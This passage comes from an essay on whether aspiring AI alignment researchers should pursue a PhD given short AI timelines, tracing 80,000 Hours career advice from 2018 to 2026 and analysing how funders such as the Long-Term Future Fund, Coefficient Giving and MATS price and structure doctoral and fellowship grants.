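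Trainees would still need a mentor to teach them what they can't learn from experiments, including whether a result matters for safety. A good MATS mentor or an experienced colleague on a safety team may teach that sooner than most PhD supervisors would.

AI could also shorten the apprenticeship at the start of a PhD, because agents are taking over carrying out other people's ideas. Sohl-Dickstein thinks that getting good work from a language model takes much the same skill as getting it from a graduate student, because both need a clearly defined task at the right level of detail. A first-year student who directs agents therefore practises part of a supervisor's job, as does a new engineer, who probably has a larger computing budget. In either case, people who have never done the work themselves may not notice when an agent gets it wrong. Sohl-Dickstein thinks students still need to understand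 what their code does, but don't need to write every line.

Someone who wants to run and check experiments on current models would probably learn faster in a mentored placement or a job with plenty of computing power. The case for a PhD is stronger where judgement depends on years of study, as in parts of mathematics or neuroscience, or where a student needs a long time to think without having to produce something every few months.

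The period when these skills are most valuable may also be short. Sohl-Dickstein expects demand for the top few per cent of people in a field to rise sharply, because AI will let them do far more, and then to fall to almost nothing as AI overtakes them. If OpenAI meets its March 2028 target, much of this period could pass while a student who starts in 2027 is still learning, whereas someone already in the fourth year of a PhD could benefit from nearly all of it. On Erdil's timelines, the period could last well into the 2030s and both students could benefit.

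Frontier labs are already planning research on a shorter timescale than a PhD. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, used to focus on a long-term effort to understand their mechanisms completely. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months, although it still does some basic science. Lindsey supports the change partly because misbehaviour that has already happened needs investigating, and partly because Lindsey worries that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

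Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, when a student who starts in autumn 2027 will still be in the first year. That student can't plan a thesis around what Anthropic needs now. They could do three projects of about 18 months each, choosing each one after finishing the last, which is the flexibility that Isola values. Or they could take up the slower work that the two teams have moved away from. Fewer people are now likely to do that work, but Sohl-Dickstein would ask whether a model in 2031 could do it in three days. The short projects look clearly better if the half-life is three years, but if it is 14 years, the slower work is a reasonable bet for a student whose supervisor is willing to wait for it.

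## How career advice about PhDs changed between 2018 and 2026

In 2018, advisers mainly discussed which employers required a PhD and how quickly someone could learn machine learning without one. They hardly mentioned when AGI might arrive. By 2026, 80,000 Hours was advising people to plan their careers around when AGI might arrive, but it no longer said much about PhDs.

### A PhD or six weeks of preparation

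In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 16 March 2018), Leike, then a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, recommended a machine learning PhD to anyone in a position to do one. Employers usually required the degree for research jobs, where Leike said the field was "the most talent constrained". DeepMind wanted to hire more people who cared about safety and had a PhD or equivalent experience, but couldn't find enough.

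Leike valued the skills learned in a PhD more than the title. He thought people who tried to become independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed, and that many were in too much of a hurry to work on safety when they could switch to it late in the PhD or afterwards. Someone who took this advice and started in autumn 2018 might not have worked on safety until about 2022. That is a reasonable plan if AGI is decades away, but Leike didn't discuss when it might arrive. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was more cautious about the degree, and said 80,000 Hours was often reluctant to recommend it to people who weren't really sure about the field.

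*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2 November 2018) presented a much faster route. Daniel Ziegler, one of its two guests, had gone on leave from a machine learning PhD at Stanford after two weeks. He later spent about six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI, which hired him as a research engineer on its safety team. The other guest, Catherine Olsson, had left a PhD in computational neuroscience after three years because she found the work solitary and the feedback slow. She told listeners that the path into safety "might be shorter than you think", since OpenAI's safety team and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, were both hiring engineers.

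Olsson also wrote *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (80,000 Hours, 2018), a guide to accompany the episode. She thought a good software engineer with a bachelor's degree might be ready to apply for some safety jobs immediately. Other jobs required machine learning experience, which she expected to take at least 200 hours of focused practice to gain. Ziegler and a housemate had read 20–30 papers at about two hours each, then programmed several of the methods. The reading took 40–60 hours in total, so most of the six weeks probably went on writing and debugging code.

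Ziegler was an unusually strong candidate. He had studied computer science at MIT, done good undergraduate research and got into Stanford. The head of OpenAI's safety team had also advised him on what to study. Olsson also limited her claim to the jobs available in 2018, and warned that some safety problems were too poorly understood for engineers to make progress on.

The two episodes disagree less than their titles suggest. Leike agreed that research engineers didn't strictly need a PhD. Ziegler said that he hadn't had to invent a research agenda because he joined a team that already had one. Inventing an agenda is what distinguishes a research lead from a research contributor. So by the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had already published the advice that many people still give, which is that people who want to set the direction of research should do a PhD, while good engineers who don't want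 to do so need only a few months of practice.

### Leike's second interview

The advice for future research leads changed little over the next few years. Shah (2021), in *FAQ*, wrote that people typically became research leads by getting a PhD in AI or a similar subject, though he knew of several who hadn't. In its early-2020s review of AI safety research careers, 80,000 Hours still described a machine learning PhD at a good university as the usual first step. It warned that academic centres and DeepMind, which had many of the best research jobs, would probably require one.

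In 2023, Leike gave 80,000 Hours a very different answer. He was now at OpenAI, hiring for its Superalignment team, which had given itself four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. He said that even research scientists on the team didn't need a PhD. He told anyone thinking of starting one, "I don't know if you'll have that much time", and advised them to work on the problem immediately. A student who started a five-year PhD that autumn would have graduated about a year after the team's deadline.

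A reader later quoted Leike in a comment on the older review. The reader had heard from several people that a PhD might no longer be the usual first step and asked whether the review should discuss the opportunity cost of starting one given plausible AI timelines.

Leike had changed his mind between the two interviews, but he had also moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. OpenAI had already hired Ziegler without a PhD in 2018, so some of the difference between the interviews reflects the difference between the two employers. Leike was also recruiting both times, and each time he recommended the background his team was looking for. But his remark about time was new, because it applied even to someone who wanted to be a research scientist and would have been good at it.

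He still thought people needed training, but he mainly wanted them to get it somewhere that would let them start useful work sooner. He said applicants generally underestimated how much they could learn in a research engineering job at another company, and he named Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford as places with good academic labs.

### The 2023 review

80,000 Hours replaced the older review in 2023 with one by Benjamin Hilton, who also recorded it as a podcast episode, *Career review* (Hilton, 2023). Gleave and Shah commented on the text before publication.

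Hilton called a PhD "practically the default" for future research leads but didn't recommend it to everyone who wanted to lead. He told readers to consider whether they could work on a useful topic, would learn more from the supervisor than from a manager in industry, and could cope with long periods of little feedback. Those who were unsure could try a research assistant job first.

In its review, 80,000 Hours linked to Lawsen's calculation and took a similar position, that the decision "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". It thought it plausible that AI would transform society by the end of the 2030s, and accepted that this was a reason to start work immediately, but thought personal fit mattered more. Jobs differ greatly in impact and in how well they suit a particular person, so the benefit of choosing the right path probably outweighs the harm from a delay. The rest of its case was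 much the same as Lawsen's: nobody can be sure when transformative AI will arrive, students can do useful research during a PhD, and they can drop out if AI turns out to be closer than expected.

The review put most weight on the research students do during the degree, but only for students with a good supervisor, working environment and topic. A student without these could lose most of five years. Personal fit is a strong reason to do a PhD when timelines are long, but when they are short, even a well-suited student may have too little time left to use what they learn.

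In a comment on Lawsen's post the same year, Todd thought delay was much more harmful, so the published advice on PhDs didn't represent everyone's view even within one organisation.

### What has moved since

The passage of time would have weakened the review's case even if forecasts had not changed. A student who started in autumn 2023 could expect to graduate in summer 2028, more than 11 years before the end of the 2030s. One who starts in autumn 2027 will graduate less than eight years before then. Many forecasters also now expect transformative AI sooner than they did.

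The job market has also changed. The review predicted that many, but not all, technical safety jobs would require a PhD. In 2026, most alignment job adverts from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute accepted experience in place of a PhD. Hilton estimated that about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI in 2022, and a later count of technical AI safety researchers found about twice as many in 2025. It is less clear what this growth means for PhDs, because a larger field also needs more leads.

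Other premises have held up better. Students can still leave, and most leads at industry labs still seem to have doctorates.

The current version of 80,000 Hours' review, *AI safety technical research*, keeps the 2023 wording on PhDs and timelines, including the line about the end of the 2030s. This is probably because nobody has revisited that part, though 80,000 Hours may have reconsidered the advice and still agree with it. 80,000 Hours has edited other passages, for instance to make clear that the estimate of 300 researchers dates from 2022, but the page still lists Samuel Bowman's alignment group at New York University, which closed in 2024. It also refers readers to a longer review of machine learning PhDs, which 80,000 Hours published in June 2017, with a warning that the review is out of date.

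### Months instead of years

80,000 Hours' newer advice is much more urgent. On 7 May 2026, Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Todd, who had just published a book of career advice based on his 15 years at 80,000 Hours. Todd described three timelines for AI that outperforms people at most tasks, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a decades-long plateau. In February, he had been shocked to hear forecasters with good records give a 10% chance that AI research would begin to be automated that year. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028.

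Todd's plan for moving into work on AI risk takes months. People start with 11 essential readings and a BlueDot course, then decide whether they are best suited to running organisations, communications and policy, or technical research. They ask people at the organisations they want to join how they could help, and what to do in the next three months to become the best candidate. They also apply widely, including to training programmes, and complete a project to show employers.

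Qureshi's summary of the interview doesn't mention PhDs. It recommends *How to get into AI safety in 3 months*, a guide by the 80,000 Hours adviser Matt Beard, which doesn't discuss them either. Beard thinks efficient, motivated people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety in three months by reading, trying small projects, meeting people in the field and applying for fellowships and jobs, though some applicants without relevant experience may first need to spend a year building skills in a job outside it.

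This is weak evidence that Todd or Beard would talk a promising student out of a PhD, because both were addressing a much wider audience than future alignment researchers. In the interview, Todd had just been talking about operations, communications, policy and government when he said that people without a background in AI could find a role within a couple of months. Few people needed a machine learning PhD for those jobs. He added that more technical researchers would still be great, but didn't give a comparable estimate of how long it takes to become one.

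Some of Todd's reasoning leaves room for a PhD. He argued that not everyone has to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior government official can do a lot in 2027, whereas most 22-year-olds have little influence yet and could reasonably prepare for a later date. He also expected messy judgement calls to become more valuable as AI automates other work. But he advised people to keep moving to whichever skills are most valuable at the time instead of looking for a permanent solution, which would be difficult for a student who has to finish a thesis on a topic chosen in 2028.

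### Advisers who disagree

Neel Nanda leads a safety team at Google DeepMind with only an undergraduate degree. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, published by 80,000 Hours, he called it a common mistake to assume that students have to finish a PhD. He described the degree as "an environment to learn and gain skills" and said students should leave if a better opportunity comes along. He also joked that the most important thing in his own career was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD".

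Nanda's advice is less hostile to the degree than the joke suggests, since a student has to start a PhD before leaving it for something better. His career shows that someone can lead a team without a doctorate, but not how often people who try this succeed. He attributed his own success mostly to luck. He has also mentored about 50 junior researchers, more than most advisers have, and seven of them now work at major AI companies.

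*How to be an AI safety research engineer* gives similar advice to people who want to be contributors. It says undergraduate and master's degrees are a better use of time than a PhD, and advises PhD students to accept if a lab offers them the chance to do real research. It adds that "sometimes it's worth starting, but not finishing a PhD." It acknowledges that degrees still help people get the most competitive jobs, but says impressive papers can do the same.

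Researchers who have supervised students or run research organisations are often more positive about PhDs. Gleave argued in 2024, a year after Leike had told people they might not have time, that more people entering AI safety should do a PhD. Isola was also enthusiastic in 2026, but he was addressing people who had already enrolled. *How to do a PhD in AI safety* explicitly leaves out the question of whether to do one.

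All these people have chosen or benefited from the route they describe, or are recruiting for it, but they agree more than their slogans suggest. Nanda, Hilton and Gleave would probably all tell a student with an excellent supervisor and no good job offer to start the PhD, though Nanda would tell the student to leave once a good offer came. They would disagree more about a student who already had a good offer.

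### Why the advice changed

The advice first changed because of job openings. In 2018, Olsson told people that they might not need a PhD, and pointed to teams that were hiring engineers. Ziegler gave the possibility that powerful AI might arrive before very long as a reason to work on safety, but he left Stanford because he had too little background in machine learning and no research agenda of his own. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than when she wrote it.

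By 2026 beginners found it hard to get safety jobs, so an increase in jobs can't explain why 80,000 Hours was talking about months that year. In its current review, 80,000 Hours warns that a shortage of managers makes these jobs difficult to get, and that some people may need several years to build up the skills. If advisers had looked only at the job market, they might well have become keener on PhDs, as Chughtai did in 2024 when he recommended that people who had finished a training programme and had no job apply for one.

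New training programmes explain part of the change. In 2018, Leike could name few alternatives to a PhD, and the main one was a residency at Google Brain, which was then one of Google's AI research groups. Beginners can now get a mentor and an income for several months from MATS or Anthropic, which makes a plan like Todd's more realistic, although most applicants don't get in. But these programmes aren't a reason to skip the degree, because if timelines are long, a student could use one to test their fit for research and then start a PhD.

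Short timelines are the reason to hurry. Leike gave this reason explicitly in 2023, and Todd's 2026 advice starts from the possibility that AI systems will soon automate AI research. Clark's forecast is an extreme example, with a 60% chance of this happening by the end of 2028, which corresponds to a half-life of about two years as of May 2026. If human research became worthless once AI research was automated, someone who did half a worker's research during a five-year PhD would have to be about 3.3 times as productive as that worker afterwards to make up the difference. That assumption is too harsh, but even someone who only partly believes Clark's forecast has good reason to change their advice.

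Harder PhD admissions probably explain very little of the change in advice. In Wiblin and Harris's March 2018 interview, Leike recommended the degree even though he called applications "extremely competitive". He blamed a shortage of professors, many of whom had left for industry, and a surge of interest in machine learning. 80,000 Hours also described admissions as very competitive in 2023 and kept the PhD as the default for future leads. Recent cuts affect who can follow that advice, but neither Todd nor Beard gives them as a reason to do something else.

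The advice to research contributors had mostly changed by the end of 2018, for reasons largely unrelated to timelines. Timelines are probably the main reason some advisers have turned against PhDs for future research leads since 2023, though training programmes have also made the alternatives easier to recommend. 80,000 Hours now tells readers in general to move within months, but in its review it still tells future leads that the date of transformative AI matters less than whether a PhD suits them.

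## What a funder's money changes

Universities, governments and professors' research grants already pay for most science PhDs, so a foundation's doctoral grant may only replace money the student would have received anyway.

Gleave argued in 2024 that more people entering AI safety should do PhDs, but in 2021, when he was helping to choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, he was often hesitant to fund them. He gave adverse selection as a big reason in the fund's grant report, *May 2021*. Most of the students the fund would want to support can easily get money elsewhere, so a disproportionate share of its applicants are people other funders have rejected.

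He made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000 from the fund for a computer science PhD in Britain. Elders had five offers, including ones from Oxford and Cambridge, but as a foreign student after Brexit wasn't eligible for most British funding. Waiting for the remaining sources would have delayed the PhD by a year. Because nationality and deadlines explained the lack of other funding, the fund could not infer anything from it about Elders's ability.

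Adverse selection is probably weaker in December 2026 than in 2021, because American universities have cut admissions and now reject some people they would have accepted before.

### What the student would have done otherwise

Suppose a foundation pays $250,000 for a five-year PhD, and the student does half as much alignment research as a full-time worker. By graduation, the student has done 2.5 years' worth of full-time work. The foundation's share of the credit depends on what would have happened without the grant.

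| Without the grant, the student would | Alignment research the grant adds by graduation | Cost per added year |
|---|---|---|
| Do the same PhD but teach part-time for two years | 0.3 years | About $830,000 |
| Do a PhD on an unrelated topic | 2.5 years | $100,000 |
| Take a job unrelated to alignment | 2.5 years | $100,000 |
| Take an alignment job and be fully productive immediately | −2.5 years | None, because the grant reduces research |

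The top row assumes ten hours of teaching a week for 30 weeks a year, or 600 hours over two years. On that assumption, the foundation pays more than $400 for each hour it frees. Gleave would have been very excited to buy an extra hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time for $50 and leaned against paying $200, though he might go four times higher or lower for a particular person. If a student would otherwise teach throughout the degree, the price falls to about $170 an hour, which is defensible for a very good student.

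The grant also frees money that someone else would have spent on the student. If an alignment professor had planned to pay the student from a research grant, the professor can now take a second alignment student, whom the foundation has in effect paid for. If the department would have paid, the extra place may go to a student in another field, such as computer graphics. Caleb Parikh, another manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, faced a similar problem when a company wanted money for a workshop (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues 2023, *April 2023*). Organisations with flexible budgets can ask funders to pay for their most attractive project and spend their own money on something else. Parikh treated the workshop grant as about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been, but didn't consider that figure reliable.

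A grant does much more for a student who would otherwise have had to work on a professor's unrelated project. It may also affect what they work on after graduating. Gleave thinks research directions are "sticky" because teams tend to hire people who have already worked on similar problems. But a funded student may still drift away from alignment. Gleave thought there was a 25% chance that one Oxford student the fund supported wouldn't move to more relevant work within three years, in which case he would regret the grant.

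For a student who wouldn't otherwise enrol, the result can be very good or harmful. Paying a software engineer to start an alignment PhD may add a researcher to the field, but if the money leads someone to turn down a good job on a safety team, the field loses one for several years. That PhD has to pass the same break-even test as before, and the foundation has also spent $250,000. Gleave thought the fund quite rarely changed someone's long-run path. When it paid for a PhD, it had probably most often just helped the person start sooner. That is still worth something if timelines are short, because with a half-life of three years, there is a 21% chance that transformative AI arrives during any year of delay.

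Work after graduation matters most when timelines are long. With a half-life of 14 years from the start of the degree, a student can expect about 13 working years between graduation and the arrival of transformative AI, assuming a 35-year career after the PhD. With a half-life of three years, they can expect only about 1.4, close to the 1.5 years' worth of research they can expect to do during the degree. A funder with long timelines should mainly ask whether the grant will keep someone in the field, while one with short timelines should care just as much about what the student will do before graduating.

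Any group of grantees will include a mixture of these people. If the foundation funds ten PhDs at $250,000 each, perhaps six of the students would have done the same PhD anyway, three would have studied something else, and one would have taken an unrelated job. The foundation would then be spending $2.5 million to change what four people work on, or $625,000 per person. If it could identify those four in advance, it would spend only $250,000 on each, so it gains more from asking applicants about their other offers than from negotiating a lower stipend.

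Funders can also duplicate each other's work. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, selected five of the eight students in the 2022 class of the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, and the two organisations split the cost of those five equally. If either had declined, the other might well have paid the full amount. Each funder's decision could therefore have made almost no difference to those five students, even if they needed one of the two grants.

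### The price of a doctoral grant

The Open Phil AI Fellowship is the best example of what such grants cost. Between 2018 and 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) committed $8.71 million to five classes totaling 40 students, or about $218,000 per student.

Open Philanthropy reported four students and $1.0 million for the 2021 class but named five people. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, lists five students and $1.3 million in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Those numbers are probably right, but using them raises the average only to about $220,000.

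Both averages are lower than the cost of a complete new PhD. Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), the call for applications to the 2022 class, offered tuition, a $40,000 annual stipend and $10,000 a year for research expenses, or $250,000 over five years before tuition. Some fellows needed less because they were already partway through their degree. Gleave, for example, joined the 2022 class in his fifth year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The Future of Life Institute's contributions also reduced Open Philanthropy's share. A foundation that pays for an entire American PhD from 2027 should expect to spend well over $250,000, unless the university waives tuition.

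The table compares the fellowship with other ways of paying for research. The training programme figures include the maximum computing budget but exclude staff, mentors, housing and meals.

| | Amount per person | Length | Amount per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | About $218,000 | Up to 5 years | At least $3,600 |
| Independent research, Adam Shimi, 2021 | $60,000 | 1 year | $5,000 |
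| Independent research, Alexander Turner, 2023 | $220,000 | 1 year | $18,300 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | About $30,000 | 10 weeks | $13,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | About $60,000 | 12 weeks | $22,400 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | About $125,000 | 4 months | $31,000 |

A PhD student costs little per month because students accept low pay and the university provides a supervisor and an office. The grants for independent research vary so much because the Long-Term Future Fund later began basing stipends on industry pay. Oliver Habryka, the manager who assessed Turner's grant, aimed to pay about 30% less than a person would earn in industry. Turner also had a record of alignment research, while Shimi was moving into the field from another part of computer science.

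For $250,000, a funder could support one PhD student, about eight fellows on the terms in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, four independent researchers for a year at Shimi's rate, or one at Turner's. The PhD is reasonably priced if each added year of alignment research costs $100,000. But if only four students in ten would otherwise have done something other than alignment research, the cost per added year is close to $250,000, unless the other six gain a lot of research time. Training programmes also support some people who would have done alignment research anyway, which raises their cost per added year in the same way.

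### Funders' decisions since 2022

Open Philanthropy lists no class of its AI Fellowship after 2022 and hasn't given a clear public reason for stopping. There is no direct evidence that it stopped paying for five-year degrees because its staff expected transformative AI sooner.

Coefficient Giving did explain why it closed a different programme, the Century Fellowship, in 2023. The fellowship gave people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years, and didn't cover tuition. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship*, staff came to think that shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, made more sense in almost all cases, so running a separate programme was a less efficient use of their time. The same reasoning could apply to doctoral fellowships, but the explanation concerns only the Century Fellowship and doesn't mention AI timelines. Coefficient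 Giving's *Technology Policy Fellowship* has also ended, and the organisation now directs people interested in that work to its general career funding.

The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 because less funding was available for projects of this kind. Bergal and colleagues estimated that, under the new standard, the fund would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. A fall in doctoral grants around that time could therefore have been unrelated to AI forecasts.

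In July 2026, Coefficient Giving still listed PhDs among the things it would fund. To qualify for its *Career development and transition funding*, applicants must be unable to find enough money elsewhere, or have funding that seriously restricts them, for example by requiring them to teach or limiting what they can research. Coefficient Giving may turn down promising people who have equivalent support. Grantees must report other income and changes in enrolment, and it may then alter the amount or length of the grant. These rules exclude much of the top row of the first table, but staff still have to judge whether an applicant would otherwise have taken a safety job.

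Cecil Abungu, who is doing a PhD on law and AI at Cambridge, said that without his grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree. Bryce Cai, who received money for a career change of three to six months, thought his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without it. Both are success stories that Coefficient Giving chose to publish, so they don't show what a typical grant achieves.

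Coefficient Giving could fund PhDs with a very small part of its budget. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it expects to commit more than $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2026, up from $168 million in 2024. It gives shorter timelines as one reason for the hurry. A new class of 40 doctoral students each year would cost about $10 million, or 1% of the 2026 total. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution, which is scaling up rigorous alignment research.

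Coefficient Giving also has a team for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. The staff profile *Claire Zabel* describes the team's job as finding and carrying out new projects that would be especially helpful in that case. The other AI teams cover particular subjects and hedge across timelines, and Coefficient Giving thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long. It hasn't ruled out slow projects, and recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

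Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a spring 2026 recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, a new grantmaker was expected to distribute at least $30 million in the first year. That is about $130,000 per working day, so a grantmaker keeping that pace would have less than two days to investigate a $250,000 doctoral grant. The 2021 fellowship had 397 applicants for five places, and reading each application for half an hour would have taken one person about five weeks.

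As timelines shortened, Coefficient Giving's AI staff put more effort into finding founders for new projects, and they closed an open call for proposals to make time. A commenter on the post about this doubted that staff time was what limited their grantmaking, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The reply was that such projects might not meet Coefficient Giving's standard, or might still be waiting for someone to investigate them. If staff time is the limit, smaller funders are better placed to assess individual students. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, averaging less than $40,000 each.

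The Future of Life Institute, which runs the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, isn't accepting applications in autumn 2026. It says it is pausing to reassess the programme's direction, and has no date for reopening. It doesn't mention AI timelines. The fellowship had already shrunk from eight students in the 2022 class to three in 2023 and two each in 2024 and 2025. It covered five years of fees and provided a $40,000 annual stipend in the United States, Britain or Canada, plus a $10,000 research fund.

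The terms also discourage fellows from joining frontier labs, which the Future of Life Institute considers harmful if the company is racing to build AGI and isn't pushing for strong, binding regulation. Fellows who take a job at one of these companies within two years of finishing must agree to donate half of their gross pay. At the minimum salary in Anthropic's alignment advert, that is more than $157,000 a year. This makes the fellowship better for funding researchers who will stay independent, but it probably deters applicants who want to keep the option of a lab job.

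OpenAI offered much shorter support in 2023, when its *Superalignment Fast Grants* gave graduate students $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. OpenAI hoped to continue the fellowship if it went well, but there is no sign of a later round. Leike contributed to the announcement, and that same year he told prospective PhD students that they might not have enough time. His advice is compatible with the grant because a student who had already started could do useful work within a year. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a different scheme for outside researchers that year.

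### Is graduate school a riskier grant than independent research?

In an online discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, a commenter argued that if graduate school is five to ten times as risky as independent research, the fund should be five to ten times as hesitant to pay for it. The commenter also thought that funding students whose work wasn't directly focused on the long-term future signalled that graduate school was the default path.

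A fund manager replied that risk doesn't increase in proportion to the length of a degree, because many people quit degrees that don't suit them. The manager also believed the fund supported far fewer people for graduate school than for independent research, and didn't think there was a great default path. But the manager partly agreed with the criticism, and was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research.

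The reply about quitting is right if people leave fairly soon. Suppose someone badly suited to a PhD has a 50% chance of leaving at the end of each year. They will spend about 1.9 years in the programme on average, so they lose about twice as much time as they would in a failed year of independent research. If the chance is only 10% a year, the average rises to about 4.1 years. The essay by the former German doctoral student suggests that the lower rate is realistic for some people, because quitting feels like failure.

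The comparison also assumes that both people have someone to tell them when their work is going badly. Gleave set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive alone. He supported Shimi partly because Shimi already had a PhD and about an hour a week of informal mentorship from an experienced alignment researcher. For a beginner without a mentor, a year of working alone could easily be a worse investment than the first year of a good PhD.

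The commenter suggested telling independent researchers that they could quit at any time and return the rest of their grant. The fund seems to have made this offer a few times. It would be more useful to PhD students, because they have more years left to give up.

### Grants that reduce the timing risk

Paying one year at a time is the simplest way for a funder to avoid committing $250,000 based on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, offered students up to $40,000 a year for living costs and paid tuition where necessary. It renewed the grant each year if the student kept working on that subject. An alignment funder could also make renewal depend on AI progress.

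If a funder pays $50,000 at the start of each year and stops when transformative AI arrives, it can expect to spend about $166,000 of the full $250,000 if the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived halves every three years, and about $227,000 if it halves every 14 years. The saving is useful only if the money can still do good after transformative AI arrives. A better reason to stop might be that AI systems have taken over the kind of research the student does, which could happen earlier.

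Under yearly renewal, the student loses security. A department may not admit someone with one guaranteed year of funding, and a student with a stable job may not leave it. These are often the people who wouldn't enrol without the grant, so the foundation can lose the students to whom its money makes the most difference. A promise of one year's notice would help. With a half-life of three years, it would raise the expected cost from $166,000 to $196,000, still well below the cost of a five-year guarantee. The Century Fellowship offered a milder version, in which fellows who left kept three extra months' pay.

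A funder could also support only the last two years of a PhD. Apple does this for AI students generally, paying two years of fees and up to $40,000 a year in living costs for students with two to three years left (UC San Diego, *Apple Scholars in AI/ML Fellowship*). If an alignment funder did the same in autumn 2027, it would cost about $100,000 per student, and the students would finish in summer 2029. If the probability that transformative AI hasn't arrived halves every three years from January 2027, it will be 55% when those students finish, and 27% when someone who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 finishes in summer 2032.

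Funding a student late in the PhD also lets a funder read the student's papers before deciding. But a fourth-year student usually has funding already, and Gleave thought people already in a programme were very likely to stay in the field. He was therefore more excited, all else equal, about paying for someone to start. The best candidate for late support is probably a strong machine learning student who wants to move to alignment but whose supervisor can only fund work on another topic. Even then, the student may have to finish the old thesis first.

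Top-ups are cheaper still. The Long-Term Future Fund, for instance, gave one Oxford student $11,579 over two years. Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year would let a poorly paid student do two to eight more productive hours of work a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. The money might pay for better equipment or a cleaner, or spare the student a second job. Gleave preferred ten researchers who each produced 1.1 units of research to 11 who each produced one, because researchers in a larger field spend more time communicating.

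Extra money for computing can change which experiments a student can run. At Amazon's 2024 price, the $75,000 that OpenAI set aside for computing and research would rent between four and five A100 GPUs for a year. The Future of Life Institute's $10,000 would rent one for about seven months. OpenAI generally hoped to pay its computing money directly to students so that they, rather than their university, could decide how to use it.

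The Cooperative AI Foundation has moved towards this kind of support. Its *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, open until 20 December 2026, advertises budgets for computing, conferences and wellbeing. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports that in the previous round, only the scholars, who ranked in the top 1% of applicants, also received living costs of up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. Top-ups take effect immediately and waste little money if transformative AI arrives early. However, they rarely create a new researcher, and they can't help someone who has no PhD place or isn't free to choose a topic.

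A funder could also pay students to take leave for a placement at a nonprofit or a lab. This would make little difference at Anthropic, which already pays its fellows well, but more at a small organisation that can't afford a stipend. Coefficient Giving's career funding already covers unpaid internships. Leave delays graduation and may interrupt a project the supervisor needs. If the placement leads to a permanent job, the funder has paid for a career move rather than a doctorate, which may be a good result but doesn't help produce future professors.

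Finally, a funder can give the money to supervisors. The Long-Term Future Fund gave David Krueger up to $200,000 for students and computing when he started an alignment group at Cambridge, and expected another fund to reimburse up to $120,000. Krueger got his job offer after many student funding deadlines had passed, and his new lab had only about two GPUs per student. Gleave expected graduates of a safety-focused group to save six months to a year of catching up on the literature and clarifying their ideas.

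Giving a professor an unrestricted grant largely avoids adverse selection, because the professor can choose from everyone who applies to the group instead of only those who failed to find money. It also saves the funder's staff time. The professor can support a new student, help a fourth-year student finish, or buy computing power if AI progresses faster than expected. The funder gives up control over these choices. Gleave acknowledged that Krueger might use the money for a student the fund would have rejected, but thought Krueger had a strong incentive to recruit well and that the fund wasn't obviously a better judge of students.

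Supervisor grants can also pay for work that would have happened anyway, especially at a rich university. Gleave didn't want to fund academic groups indiscriminately, and expected the quality of PhD applicants to drop significantly outside the top 20 or so universities. Other funders have spread their money more widely. Three professors at Ohio State University won $500,000 for AI safety research from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, according to the university's *Event Recap*. At $50,000 per student per year, the whole grant would pay for ten years of doctoral work, which the professors could divide among students at different stages.

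Gleave thought Krueger's grant was barely worth making if he counted only its effects before more mentors became available. The case for a similar grant may be stronger in 2026, at least for an American professor who has alignment students ready to start and has just lost the federal money to pay them.
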